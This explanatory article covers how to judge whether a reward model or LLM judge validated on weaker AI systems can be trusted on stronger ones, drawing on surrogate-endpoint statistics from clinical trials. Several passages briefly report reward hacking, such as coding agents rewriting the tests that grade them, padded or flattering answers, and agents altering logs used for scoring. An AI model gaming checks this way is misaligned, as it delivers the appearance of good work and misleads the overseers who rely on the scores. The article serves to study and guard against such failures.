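# When validating a reward proxy on weak AI systems justifies trusting it on stronger ones

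## Reward proxies and surrogate endpoints

A reward proxy is a measurable score that AI developers use in place of the true outcome, which is what they actually want from a system. The true outcome may be an accurate medical summary or a program that works in every case. Measuring it directly requires experts and takes more time and money than computing the score. Developers use the score to train AI systems, choose among a system's answers and compare versions. The main example is a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

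Before relying on a proxy, careful developers compare it with a gold score, the best practical measurement of the true outcome. They can make this comparison only on outputs from existing systems. They then use the proxy to train or judge more capable systems, on which nobody has made the comparison. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades. Clinical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting for strokes or deaths, and some treatments have improved the surrogate but harmed patients.

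### Learning a score from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's comparisons of answers instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model.

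The data for the second step are pairs. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. The reward model is itself usually a language model, with an added output that returns a single number, r, for each answer. To connect that number with the raters' choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

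P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair, which *HPS* (2025) gives in full, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

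The formula uses only differences between scores, so the score has no natural zero, and adding 100 to every answer's score changes nothing. The pairs also don't directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any they contain. The network still scores such answers, but by extrapolation.

Some developers use a language model as a judge instead of a reward model, often with a written rubric. Others use automatic checks, such as unit tests for code or a known final answer in mathematics. Lambert treats training on these "verifiable rewards" as a separate stage that is now used alongside RLHF. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this training is also vulnerable to reward hacking, since a check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess that follows invented reasoning.

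### Two ways to optimise against it

A policy is an AI system viewed as a rule that produces outputs. The simplest way to raise its score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring answer, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model over many rounds. In each round, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

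Both methods move the policy away from its starting point, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and an old policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

with the sum running over all outputs y. In words: take an output that the new policy produces, ask how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one, take the logarithm, and average over everything the new policy produces. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

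Best-of-n has a convenient formula. Rank the old policy's outputs by score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given output. That output wins if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could have been the winner. Best-of-n therefore makes the output n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

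KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. An answer chosen by best-of-16 is, on a geometric average, about six times as likely as it was under the old policy. The divergence grows slowly with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt and reached only about 10 nats. The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer, choosing the best of sixteen copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

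The formula does not depend on the quality of the score, so best-of-16 selection using random numbers as scores also gives a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and it does not compare well across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, which means pushing the proxy so far that the gold score stalls or falls.

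In RLHF, developers usually penalise the policy π for diverging from the starting policy π₀. They maximise the average reward minus β·KL(π ‖ π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model was fitted. The exact solution multiplies each output's probability under π₀ by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 22,000, whereas best-of-16 sampling can never multiply any output's probability by more than 16.

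A judge that is wrong only on rare outputs can look accurate in validation and still fail when a policy is optimised against it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a toy case with one good answer and a set of bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose that the old policy gives a bad answer once in a thousand times, and that the judge scores bad answers one point above the good one when they are really one point below. If experts label 500 ordinary outputs, there is a 61 per cent chance that they see no bad answer. The judge's average error on ordinary outputs is 0.002 points. Best-of-16 against this judge returns a bad answer 1.6 per cent of the time. The exact solution to KL-regularised reward maximisation with β = 0.1 returns one 96 per cent of the time, and the judge's average error on that solution's outputs is 1.9 points. Real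 training only approximates the exact solution, but a shift towards outputs the judge overrates is still a concern.

### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

An endpoint is whatever a clinical trial measures in its patients. Some endpoints matter for their own sake, namely whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute, such as a laboratory value or a scan, that researchers expect to predict one of these. The classic example is blood pressure. Ellenberg (1993) points out in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit. But many trials have shown that lowering it reduces strokes and heart attacks, so the maker of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

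Surrogate endpoints make trials faster. Strokes are uncommon and take years to accumulate, whereas a change in blood pressure shows up soon and in a smaller group of patients. Each additional year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). Sometimes a trial on the real outcome would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45 per cent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate (FDA, *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*).

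The agency grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A surrogate is "validated" when strong clinical evidence shows that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, after which the company must confirm the benefit in further trials. A "candidate" is still under study. Correlation is not enough for validation, because a drug that improves a reading may do nothing for patients even if those with better readings live longer. The statisticians Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", a line that *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* discusses.

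Validating a surrogate in one setting also doesn't establish that it works in others. Progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The Institute for Progress notes that the FDA used it to approve bevacizumab for breast cancer and later withdrew the approval. The FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* says that even validated surrogates have misled in new settings, usually because the treatment had other effects that the surrogate did not measure. In the best-known case, the CAST trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats raised the death rate.

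### The correspondence, and where it is weak

The two fields line up as follows.

| Medicine | AI |
|---|---|
| Patient | Output: one answer, or one run of an agent |
| Treatment | System change: more training, more search, a larger model |
| Drug class | Intervention class: the kinds of system change already tested |
| Surrogate endpoint | Reward proxy |
| Survival or health | True outcome |

The third row is the least familiar and probably the most important. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* has a column for each drug's mechanism of action. The table lists cholesterol as a surrogate for lipid-lowering drugs, and marks blood pressure in hypertension as "mechanism agnostic" because drugs with many different mechanisms have supported its use. AI has no agreed list like this, and it is unclear whether a model ten times larger is more like a higher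 dose of the same drug or a different drug.

The analogy with medicine is weakest on search, because a drug is a fixed molecule and can't find another way to lower a reading. A company that screens thousands of compounds for their effect on a blood test does apply some selection, much like best-of-n, but the selection ends once the company has picked a molecule. Training a policy repeats the selection at every step, against the same score, and reinforces whatever raises it. Wang and colleagues collect the results, which range from padded and flattering answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade them. In medicine, surrogates failed under comparatively little pressure to exploit the gap between surrogate and outcome, so those failures may understate the risk in AI.

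However, AI developers can repeat their experiments. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies of three sizes on them. By contrast, the effort to qualify bone mineral density as a surrogate for fractures ran from 2013 to December 2025, even though it needed no new trial data, according to the Institute for Progress. A developer can also give the same prompt to the old policy and the new one, whereas no trial can observe one patient's survival under two treatments. Finally, developers can read the outputs, including those with suspiciously high scores.

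Labels are easy to obtain here partly because of the choice of gold score. Gao and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues, use a large reward model's score in place of the true outcome, so each label requires only computation. When the true outcome is a physician's opinion of a draft clinical note, the sort of case that concerns Dandapanthula and colleagues, labels are scarce again and much of the advantage is lost.

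Economists and AI researchers discuss such failures as examples of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms. In the regressional form, selecting the outputs with the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate those scores, so the chosen outputs are worse than they look. In the extremal form, optimisation reaches outputs unlike any the developers had observed, where the old relationship does not hold. The causal form arises from intervening on something that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In the adversarial form, an agent with its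 own goals exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extrapolate to models that could.

### The question to ask of a validation result

A developer has measured a relationship between a proxy and the true outcome on a known set of policies, and wants to rely on it for a more capable policy. To judge whether this is justified, we need to know which relationship the developer measured, on which systems, and what must stay fixed for it to hold in the stronger system.

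A reward proxy can be valid in at least two senses. It has individual-level validity if its score predicts the quality of single outputs. It has trial-level validity if, across many changes to the system, the gain in score predicts the gain in the true outcome. A decision to train or release a new system needs something like trial-level validity. The toy judge above passes the individual-level test on ordinary outputs but fails badly once a policy has been optimised against it.

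A claim that a reward proxy is valid should also specify the systems it covers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) does this by defining a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward under a particular base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the score leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. Similarly, in medicine, *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* says that a surrogate endpoint means little until someone specifies the clinical endpoint, the class of intervention and the population.

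Carrying the relationship between a proxy and the true outcome over to a new system is called transport. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) requires that calibration fitted under the old policy be right on average under the new one. Calibration is the rule that converts a judge's score into an expected true outcome. The toy judge was off by 0.002 points before optimisation and by 1.9 after. The FDA does not assume transport either. It accepts bone density as the endpoint for osteoporosis in men only after evidence from vertebral fractures has established efficacy in postmenopausal women.

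When a chatbot writes single answers and the reward model, prompts and standard of quality stay fixed, each possible answer has the same score and the same true quality whichever policy writes it. A stronger policy changes only the mix of answers, so whether the validation still holds depends on whether that policy favours answers the validation didn't cover. An agent that acts on its surroundings is a harder case because it may be able to alter the tests, logs or records used to compute the score. The measurement can then change along with the mix of outputs.

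## Prentice's test and what a proxy must capture

The most direct way to validate a proxy is to test it on individual cases, such as patients in a randomised trial or outputs from an old policy and a new one, each with a proxy score and an expert's verdict. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set a stricter standard than checking that high scores go with good verdicts, and most later work on surrogates either builds on his standard or criticises it.

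### The definition and its four conditions

Under the definition in Prentice's *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), a test of the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of the hypothesis that it has no effect on the true outcome. The treatment must therefore affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, or neither.

A treatment can improve a biological marker without improving the patient's outcome, or the reverse. In Concorde, an HIV trial that May and Gillen describe in *Introduction to Clinical Trials* (2018), immediate treatment with zidovudine raised patients' counts of CD4 immune cells within three months, but three-year survival was 92 per cent with immediate treatment and 93 per cent in the placebo group. In an inherited immune disorder, gamma interferon cut serious infections by 70 per cent but left the biological markers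 essentially unchanged.

The definition also makes a surrogate's validity depend on the treatments being compared. A reward model might therefore be a valid surrogate for comparing two checkpoints of one training run but a poor one for comparing either checkpoint with a policy that can search the web.

Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate, T the true outcome and f(T | Z) the distribution of T for a given Z. For AI, Z is the policy, S the proxy score and T the quality of the output. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) writes Prentice's requirements as four conditions.

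| Condition | Meaning for a reward proxy |
|---|---|
| f(T \| Z) ≠ f(T) | The policies differ in quality |
| f(S \| Z) ≠ f(S) | The policies differ in score |
| f(T \| S) ≠ f(T) | The score predicts quality |
| f(T \| S, Z) = f(T \| S) | Among outputs with the same score, the policies do not differ in quality |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that once we know an output's score, learning which policy wrote it tells us nothing more about its quality. This would be trivially true if we knew a chatbot's full answer, but many different answers can share the same score. If the new policy's answers at a given score are worse than the old policy's, the condition fails.

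To see why this condition does most of the work, split a policy's quality by score:

P(good | Z) = Σ P(good | S = s, Z) · P(S = s | Z)

If the last condition holds, Z drops out of the first factor, and a change of policy can affect average quality only by changing how often each score occurs. With two scores, high and low, the gain in average quality equals the increase in the share of high scores times the difference in average quality between high-scored and low-scored outputs.

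With more than two scores, effects can cancel, as in this case adapted from Buyse and Molenberghs. Outputs with low, middle and high scores are good 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time under both policies. The old policy's outputs split 10, 60 and 30 per cent across the three scores, and the new policy's split 30, 20 and 50. Both policies are good 56 per cent of the time, although their scores differ. The score therefore satisfies the last condition but not Prentice's definition. A developer who averages quality over the new mix of scores still predicts the new policy's quality correctly, so the last condition is the one to check when predicting quality.

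### A worked example

Suppose that half of the old policy's outputs score high. Experts find that 80 per cent of the high-scored outputs and 20 per cent of the low-scored ones are good, so 50 per cent are good overall. The new policy scores high 80 per cent of the time. If the old relationship between score and quality still holds, the share of good outputs is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Now suppose that only half of the new policy's high-scored outputs are good. The true figure is

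0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

| | Old policy | New policy, predicted | New policy, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that score high | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Good, among high-scored | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Good, among low-scored | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Good overall | 50% | 68% | 44% |

The proxy predicts that quality will rise by 18 points, but it falls by 6. This error isn't visible in the scores, because the predicted and actual columns have the same share of high scores. Within the new policy, high-scored outputs are also still more likely to be good than low-scored ones (50 per cent compared with 20 per cent).

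The new policy breaks even with the old one when 0.8q + 0.04 = 0.5, which gives q = 57.5 per cent. Above that, the new policy is better, but by less than the proxy predicts if q is below 80 per cent. A smaller gain in score leaves less room for error. If the new policy scored high only 55 per cent of the time, the break-even point would be about 74.5 per cent, so a fairly small drop in q from 80 per cent would cancel the improvement.

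### The test as a regression

With labelled outputs from both policies, a developer can check the last condition by fitting

log-odds(good) = a + b·S + c·Z + d·S·Z

where Z is 0 for the old policy and 1 for the new one. The condition requires c and d to be zero. A non-zero c means that, for a given score, the new policy's outputs are better or worse by the same amount (in log-odds) everywhere on the scale. A non-zero d means that an extra point of score is worth more or less under the new policy. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, recommend testing d first and then, if there is no sign of an interaction, dropping it and testing c. The order matters in the worked example. With low scores coded as 0 and high scores as 1, c is exactly zero and the whole problem is in d, which is −1.39.

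A significant c or d is strong evidence against the proxy, but failing to find one is only weak evidence for it, as Freedman and colleagues stress, because the sample may be too small. If experts labelled 100 high-scored outputs from each policy, they would almost certainly detect a fall in the share of good outputs from 80 to 50 per cent, but they would detect a fall from 80 to 75 per cent only about 13 per cent of the time. Detecting the smaller fall four times out of five would take about 1,100 labels per policy.

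The regression also requires the two policies' scores to overlap. If the new policy's outputs all score higher than anything the old policy wrote, there are no old outputs at those scores to compare them with, and the fitted line is an extrapolation. This is likely with a much stronger policy, which is when the developer most needs the answer.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a weaker check

Developers more often report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. This measures ordering, whereas Prentice's condition requires a given score to indicate the same quality under each policy. A reward model could have 100 per cent accuracy within each policy but give the new policy's answers an extra point for their length. A new answer that scores 5 would then be only as good as an old one that scores 4, and a comparison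 of average scores would overrate the new policy by one point.

A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still rank two policies wrongly. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that a judge only rescales the difference between two policies if its error rates are the same on both, but can reverse the difference if they are not. Suppose policy A's outputs are good 60 per cent of the time and policy B's 55 per cent. The judge passes 90 per cent of good outputs from either policy, but it passes 10 per cent of A's bad outputs and 30 per cent of B's. It agrees with the human labels on 90 per cent of A's outputs and 81 per cent of B's. Yet it passes 58 per cent of A's outputs and 63 per cent of B's, so the worse policy gets the higher score.

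A score can also predict quality without adding to the information the developer already has. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for known software bugs and language-model judges score the 1,255 attempts. The gold outcome came from running each test against the real bug fix, which neither the agents nor the judges had seen. When a successful attempt was paired with a failed one, a 14-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring gave the successful one the higher score 70 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. But once a regression included the cost of the attempt and the visible result of running the test on the buggy code, that judge's score added no predictive power distinguishable from zero. A 32-billion-parameter judge's score added 0.050 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ordering is 1.

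Yan and colleagues used a regression to test whether the score adds anything to other variables, which is nearly the reverse of Prentice's condition that the policy add nothing to the score. Both approaches take the precaution of keeping the gold outcome separate from the proxy. When Yan and colleagues gave the largest judge the visible result, its standalone accuracy rose by 0.103. A validation that lets such information leak into the score will overestimate what the judge can infer from the agent's work.

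### The proportion of the effect explained

Since nobody can prove that c and d are exactly zero, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for. Fit the effect of treatment on the true outcome twice, once without the surrogate (β) and once with it (β_S). The proportion explained is

PE = 1 − β_S / β

If a surrogate is perfect, the treatment effect after adjusting for it (β_S) is zero, and the proportion of the effect explained (PE) is 1. One example is a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in about 3,800 men. Adjusting for cholesterol after one year shrank the drug's estimated effect on heart disease from −0.261 to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the PE ran from 0.07 to 5.91.

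An interval that wide is useless, and such intervals are typical because PE divides by the treatment effect on the true outcome, which most trials estimate poorly. Freedman and colleagues calculate that a reasonably precise PE requires that effect to be at least four times its standard error. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that anyone who could measure the effect that well would hardly need a surrogate. In their example, a trial of 190 patients with an eye disease, loss of vision at six months strongly predicted loss at one year (odds ratio 19), but the PE was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

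PE can also fall below 0 or above 1, so it is not really a proportion. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, lists estimates of 1.34 for an ovarian cancer surrogate and −0.94 for one in schizophrenia. In the worked example, the change in score should have added 18 percentage points of quality, but the shift in what a high score means took away 24. The total effect is −6, and the PE is 1 − (−24)/(−6), or −3. If 60 per cent of the new policy's high-scored outputs were good instead of 50, the total effect would be +2 and the PE would be 9. At the break-even of 57.5 per cent, the PE is undefined. These figures use probabilities instead of Freedman's logistic coefficients, but any such ratio is unstable when the total effect is near zero.

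Buyse and Molenberghs suggest reporting two quantities instead. The adjusted association measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome among patients on the same treatment. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial of 190 patients, the adjusted association was an odds ratio of 18.5, with an interval from 8.9 to 38.8, so the surrogate clearly predicted individual patients' outcomes well. The relative effect was 0.94, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15, so the trial showed very little about how a treatment's effect on the surrogate carries over to the outcome.

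### Is full capture the right demand?

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would meet his criteria. He discusses advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it almost never kill, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports*, the CONSORT-Surrogate guideline, now calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

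For many decisions the condition is stricter than necessary. If 70 per cent of the new policy's high-scored outputs were good, the regression would reject the proxy given enough labels, even though quality would have risen from 50 to 60 per cent. A developer who only wanted to know whether the new policy was better would have got the right answer. Schultzberg proves more generally that Prentice's condition can hold within every system change even when gains in score don't predict gains in the true outcome across changes. One reason is that the relationship between score and outcome, though the same for both systems in each comparison, may differ between comparisons. Schultzberg also proves that the condition can fail within every change even when the two gains are always equal.

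A useful proxy may also fail Prentice's test because its measurements are noisy. A person's cholesterol varies a good deal, so Freedman and colleagues note that adjusting for a single reading would leave some treatment effect behind even if cholesterol explained the whole effect. A language-model judge whose score changes from run to run has the same problem, and averaging several runs would reduce it.

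The more serious objection is confounding. Randomisation makes the treatment groups comparable overall, but patients with the same surrogate value can still differ systematically between groups because treatment affects the surrogate. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) adds that adjusting for this is difficult when nobody knows which other variables matter.

Prompt difficulty can do this in AI. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and both policies give good answers to 80 per cent of the easy prompts and 20 per cent of the hard ones. The old policy scores high on all the easy prompts and none of the hard ones. The new policy writes more confidently, which earns it high scores on 60 per cent of the hard prompts as well, with no change in quality. It now scores high 80 per cent of the time, and 57.5 per cent of its high-scored outputs are good, exactly the break-even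 figure. The regression shows a large policy effect and rightly rejects the proxy, even though the new policy answers every prompt as well as the old one did. The score predicted quality under the old policy only because both depended on difficulty. In other cases, the same kind of mixing can hide a real difference between policies and let a bad proxy pass.

The medical idea of mediation also applies only partly here. Lowering blood pressure may itself prevent a stroke, but a reward model scores a finished answer, and the score cannot improve that answer. Score and quality both depend on the text. For a reward proxy, then, Prentice's condition is best read as a claim about prediction, and passing the test doesn't show that raising the score will raise quality.

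### Principal stratification

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around the confounding (reviewed in Weir and Taylor's *Informed decision-making*, 2022). Each patient has two potential surrogate values, S(0) under the old treatment and S(1) under the new one. Patients with the same pair form a principal stratum. Because the pair covers both treatments, a patient's stratum doesn't depend on which one they receive, so comparing patients on the old and new treatments within a stratum is fair.

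Frangakis and Rubin required that where the treatment doesn't change the surrogate, it doesn't change the true outcome either. They called this causal necessity. Wolfson and Henn describe a later version that adds a sufficiency condition, which requires a large enough change in the surrogate to come with some change in the outcome.

Nobody can see which stratum a patient belongs to, because each patient receives only one treatment. The same problem arises in the worked example if the policies are the treatments and each prompt goes to only one of them. The old policy scores high on 50 per cent of prompts and the new one on 80 per cent. The share of prompts on which both would score high could then be anything from 30 to 50 per cent, and even unlimited data of this kind would not narrow the range. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable. If the new policy never lowers a score, the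 share is 50 per cent, but the data cannot confirm that assumption.

AI developers can largely avoid this problem, since they can run both policies on every prompt, find the prompts where the score stayed the same, and check whether quality did too. Because sampling makes answers vary, they would need to average over several answers per prompt.

Causal necessity is too weak by itself, even when we can observe the strata. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the new policy doesn't change quality on any prompt, so quality stays the same wherever the score does. The proxy therefore satisfies causal necessity, although none of the gain in score reflects better quality. It fails only the sufficiency condition, because quality doesn't improve on the hard prompts where the score rises.

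Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, objects that the definition rests only on what happened in the original study. He notes that a plain correlation would be enough if conditions never changed, so a definition of surrogacy has to include the change in conditions that the surrogate is supposed to remain valid under. His objection also applies to Prentice's regression. Both methods need gold labels from the old and new policies, which a developer hopes to do without when a stronger policy arrives. Passing on two existing policies shows only that the proxy captured the change between them. To learn whether it is likely to capture the next change, the developer needs evidence of trial-level validity, which takes many changes to establish.

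## Testing the proxy across many trials or systems

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the true outcome. Molenberghs points out that calculating the relative effect, the second divided by the first, therefore amounts to fitting a regression line through the origin and one data point. One point can't show how far the next trial is likely to fall from that line. In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a model that treats each trial as one observation. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes this model as an accepted way to assess surrogates when researchers have patient-level data from several randomised trials.

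### The two-level model

For patient j in trial i, let Z be 1 under the new treatment and 0 under the old one. The first level of the model describes patients:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i·Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i·Z_ij + ε_Tij

Here μ_Si and μ_Ti are the trial's average surrogate and true outcome under the old treatment, α_i is the new treatment's effect on the surrogate, and β_i is its effect on the true outcome. The two ε terms are a patient's differences from the averages of their treatment group. The second level treats the four trial-specific numbers as draws from a population of trials and estimates how they vary together.

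Each level has its own R². The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the two ε terms. It is high if patients who do better on the surrogate than others in their group also do better on the true outcome. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the surrogate accounts for across trials. The full version predicts β from both α and the surrogate's average under the old treatment. The simpler version uses only α:

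R²_trial = Cov(α, β)² / (Var(α) · Var(β))

For a reward proxy, a trial corresponds to a change to the system, a patient to a prompt, α to the gain in proxy score, and β to the gain in the true outcome.

In the eye trial of 190 patients, the relative effect was too imprecise to use. Molenberghs instead treats each of the 36 centres as a small trial, which gives a trial-level R² of 0.69 (95 per cent interval 0.52 to 0.86) and an individual-level R² of 0.48. Some centres had only two patients, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the surrogate.

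A high R² still leaves a good deal of uncertainty about the next trial. Even with unlimited data, the variance of the error in predicting β is (1 − R²_trial)·Var(β). At an R² of 0.9, the typical error is therefore 32 per cent of what it would be if researchers ignored the surrogate and assumed that every new treatment had the average effect, and at an R² of 0.5 it is 71 per cent. Real predictions are less accurate because researchers must estimate the relationship from a limited number of trials and the new α from a limited number of patients.

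### The surrogate threshold effect

In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect to help regulators judge whether a particular drug works, which they can't learn from a correlation. Researchers plot each past trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate (α) on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true outcome (β) on the vertical. They fit a line and draw a band around it that should contain a new trial's β 95 per cent of the time. The threshold is the value of α at which the lower edge of the band crosses zero. If a new treatment's effect on the surrogate is larger than that, researchers can predict some benefit on the true outcome.

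*Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* (Aprile, Fontanella and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from chemotherapy for advanced disease, with progression-free survival as the surrogate. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.77. A hazard ratio is the rate of events under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one, so a new regimen had to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 23 per cent for the surrogate to predict longer survival.

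Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of medical treatments, has unusually explicit rules for using such results. Its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) sets two cut-offs for R, the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the true outcome. When the validation studies are highly reliable, the rules work as follows.

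| Correlation across past trials | What an effect on the surrogate can establish |
|---|---|
| High: 95% interval for R entirely at or above 0.85 | Proof of an effect on the true outcome |
| Unclear | Proof if the 95% interval for the new effect lies wholly beyond the threshold effect; an "indication" if only the 80% interval does |
| Low: 95% interval for R entirely at or below 0.7 | Nothing |

Less reliable validation studies support weaker conclusions. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, call the cut-offs for correlation strength arbitrary but useful. They note that a surrogate with an R of 0.7 explains only about half of the variation in treatment effects on survival (R² = 0.49). They also warn that researchers can try many thresholds until one appears to work by chance.

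### How many trials it takes

Meeting the higher cut-off takes many trials. Under Fisher's standard approximation for correlations, the lower confidence limit reaches 0.85 with about 15 trials if the observed R is 0.95, and with about 86 if it is 0.90. Both figures assume that the effects in every trial are measured without error.

The threshold effect requires less data, but still a lot. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated sets of five trials with 1,000 patients each, in which treatment cut the rates of both surrogate events and deaths by 30 per cent. The evidence met the standard for proof only about 40 per cent of the time. With ten such trials, it met the weaker standard, based on an 80 per cent interval, only four times out of five.

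Buch and Schönstein, who work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, suggest that looser standards might help. In their simulations, the correlation method did worse than the threshold effect in every scenario. But they had set the true correlation at 0.85, so the lower confidence limit of the estimated correlation would rarely exceed 0.85, however many trials they added.

One conflicting trial is also weak evidence against a surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials in which the surrogate was valid. The trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76 per cent of the time but an effect on mortality only 37 per cent, so many trials of a valid surrogate will find a significant effect on the surrogate and no significant effect on mortality.

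### The medical record

The colon cancer results below come from Kemp and Prasad, and the results for the other cancers come from *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. A pathological complete response means surgeons find no invasive cancer left after drug treatment.

| Surrogate and setting | True outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
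|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival, colon cancer after surgery | Overall survival | 15 | 0.90 |
| Disease-free survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
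| Pathological complete response, operable breast cancer | Event-free survival | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |

Disease-free survival in colon cancer is one of the clearest successes, but IQWiG did not accept it as proven in 2011. Both validation studies it reviewed found a high correlation, but IQWiG rated their reliability as low. Across the colon and breast cancer studies, it often found that the selection of trials was unclear and that the interventions were mixed.

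Disease-free survival also did well in HER2-positive breast cancer, in which tumours make too much of a growth-promoting protein. The surrogate could save years, since it takes about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about thirteen for a fifth to die. However, the lower limit for R² was 0.67, which corresponds to an R of 0.82, just short of IQWiG's cut-off for a high correlation.

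Pathological complete response predicted outcomes well at the individual level but poorly at the trial level. Among 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across the 12 trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on event-free survival. Critics objected that there were only 12 trials, which mixed tumour types and compared very different treatments. The relationship could be stronger within a narrower class of trials, but the strong association among patients isn't evidence that it is.

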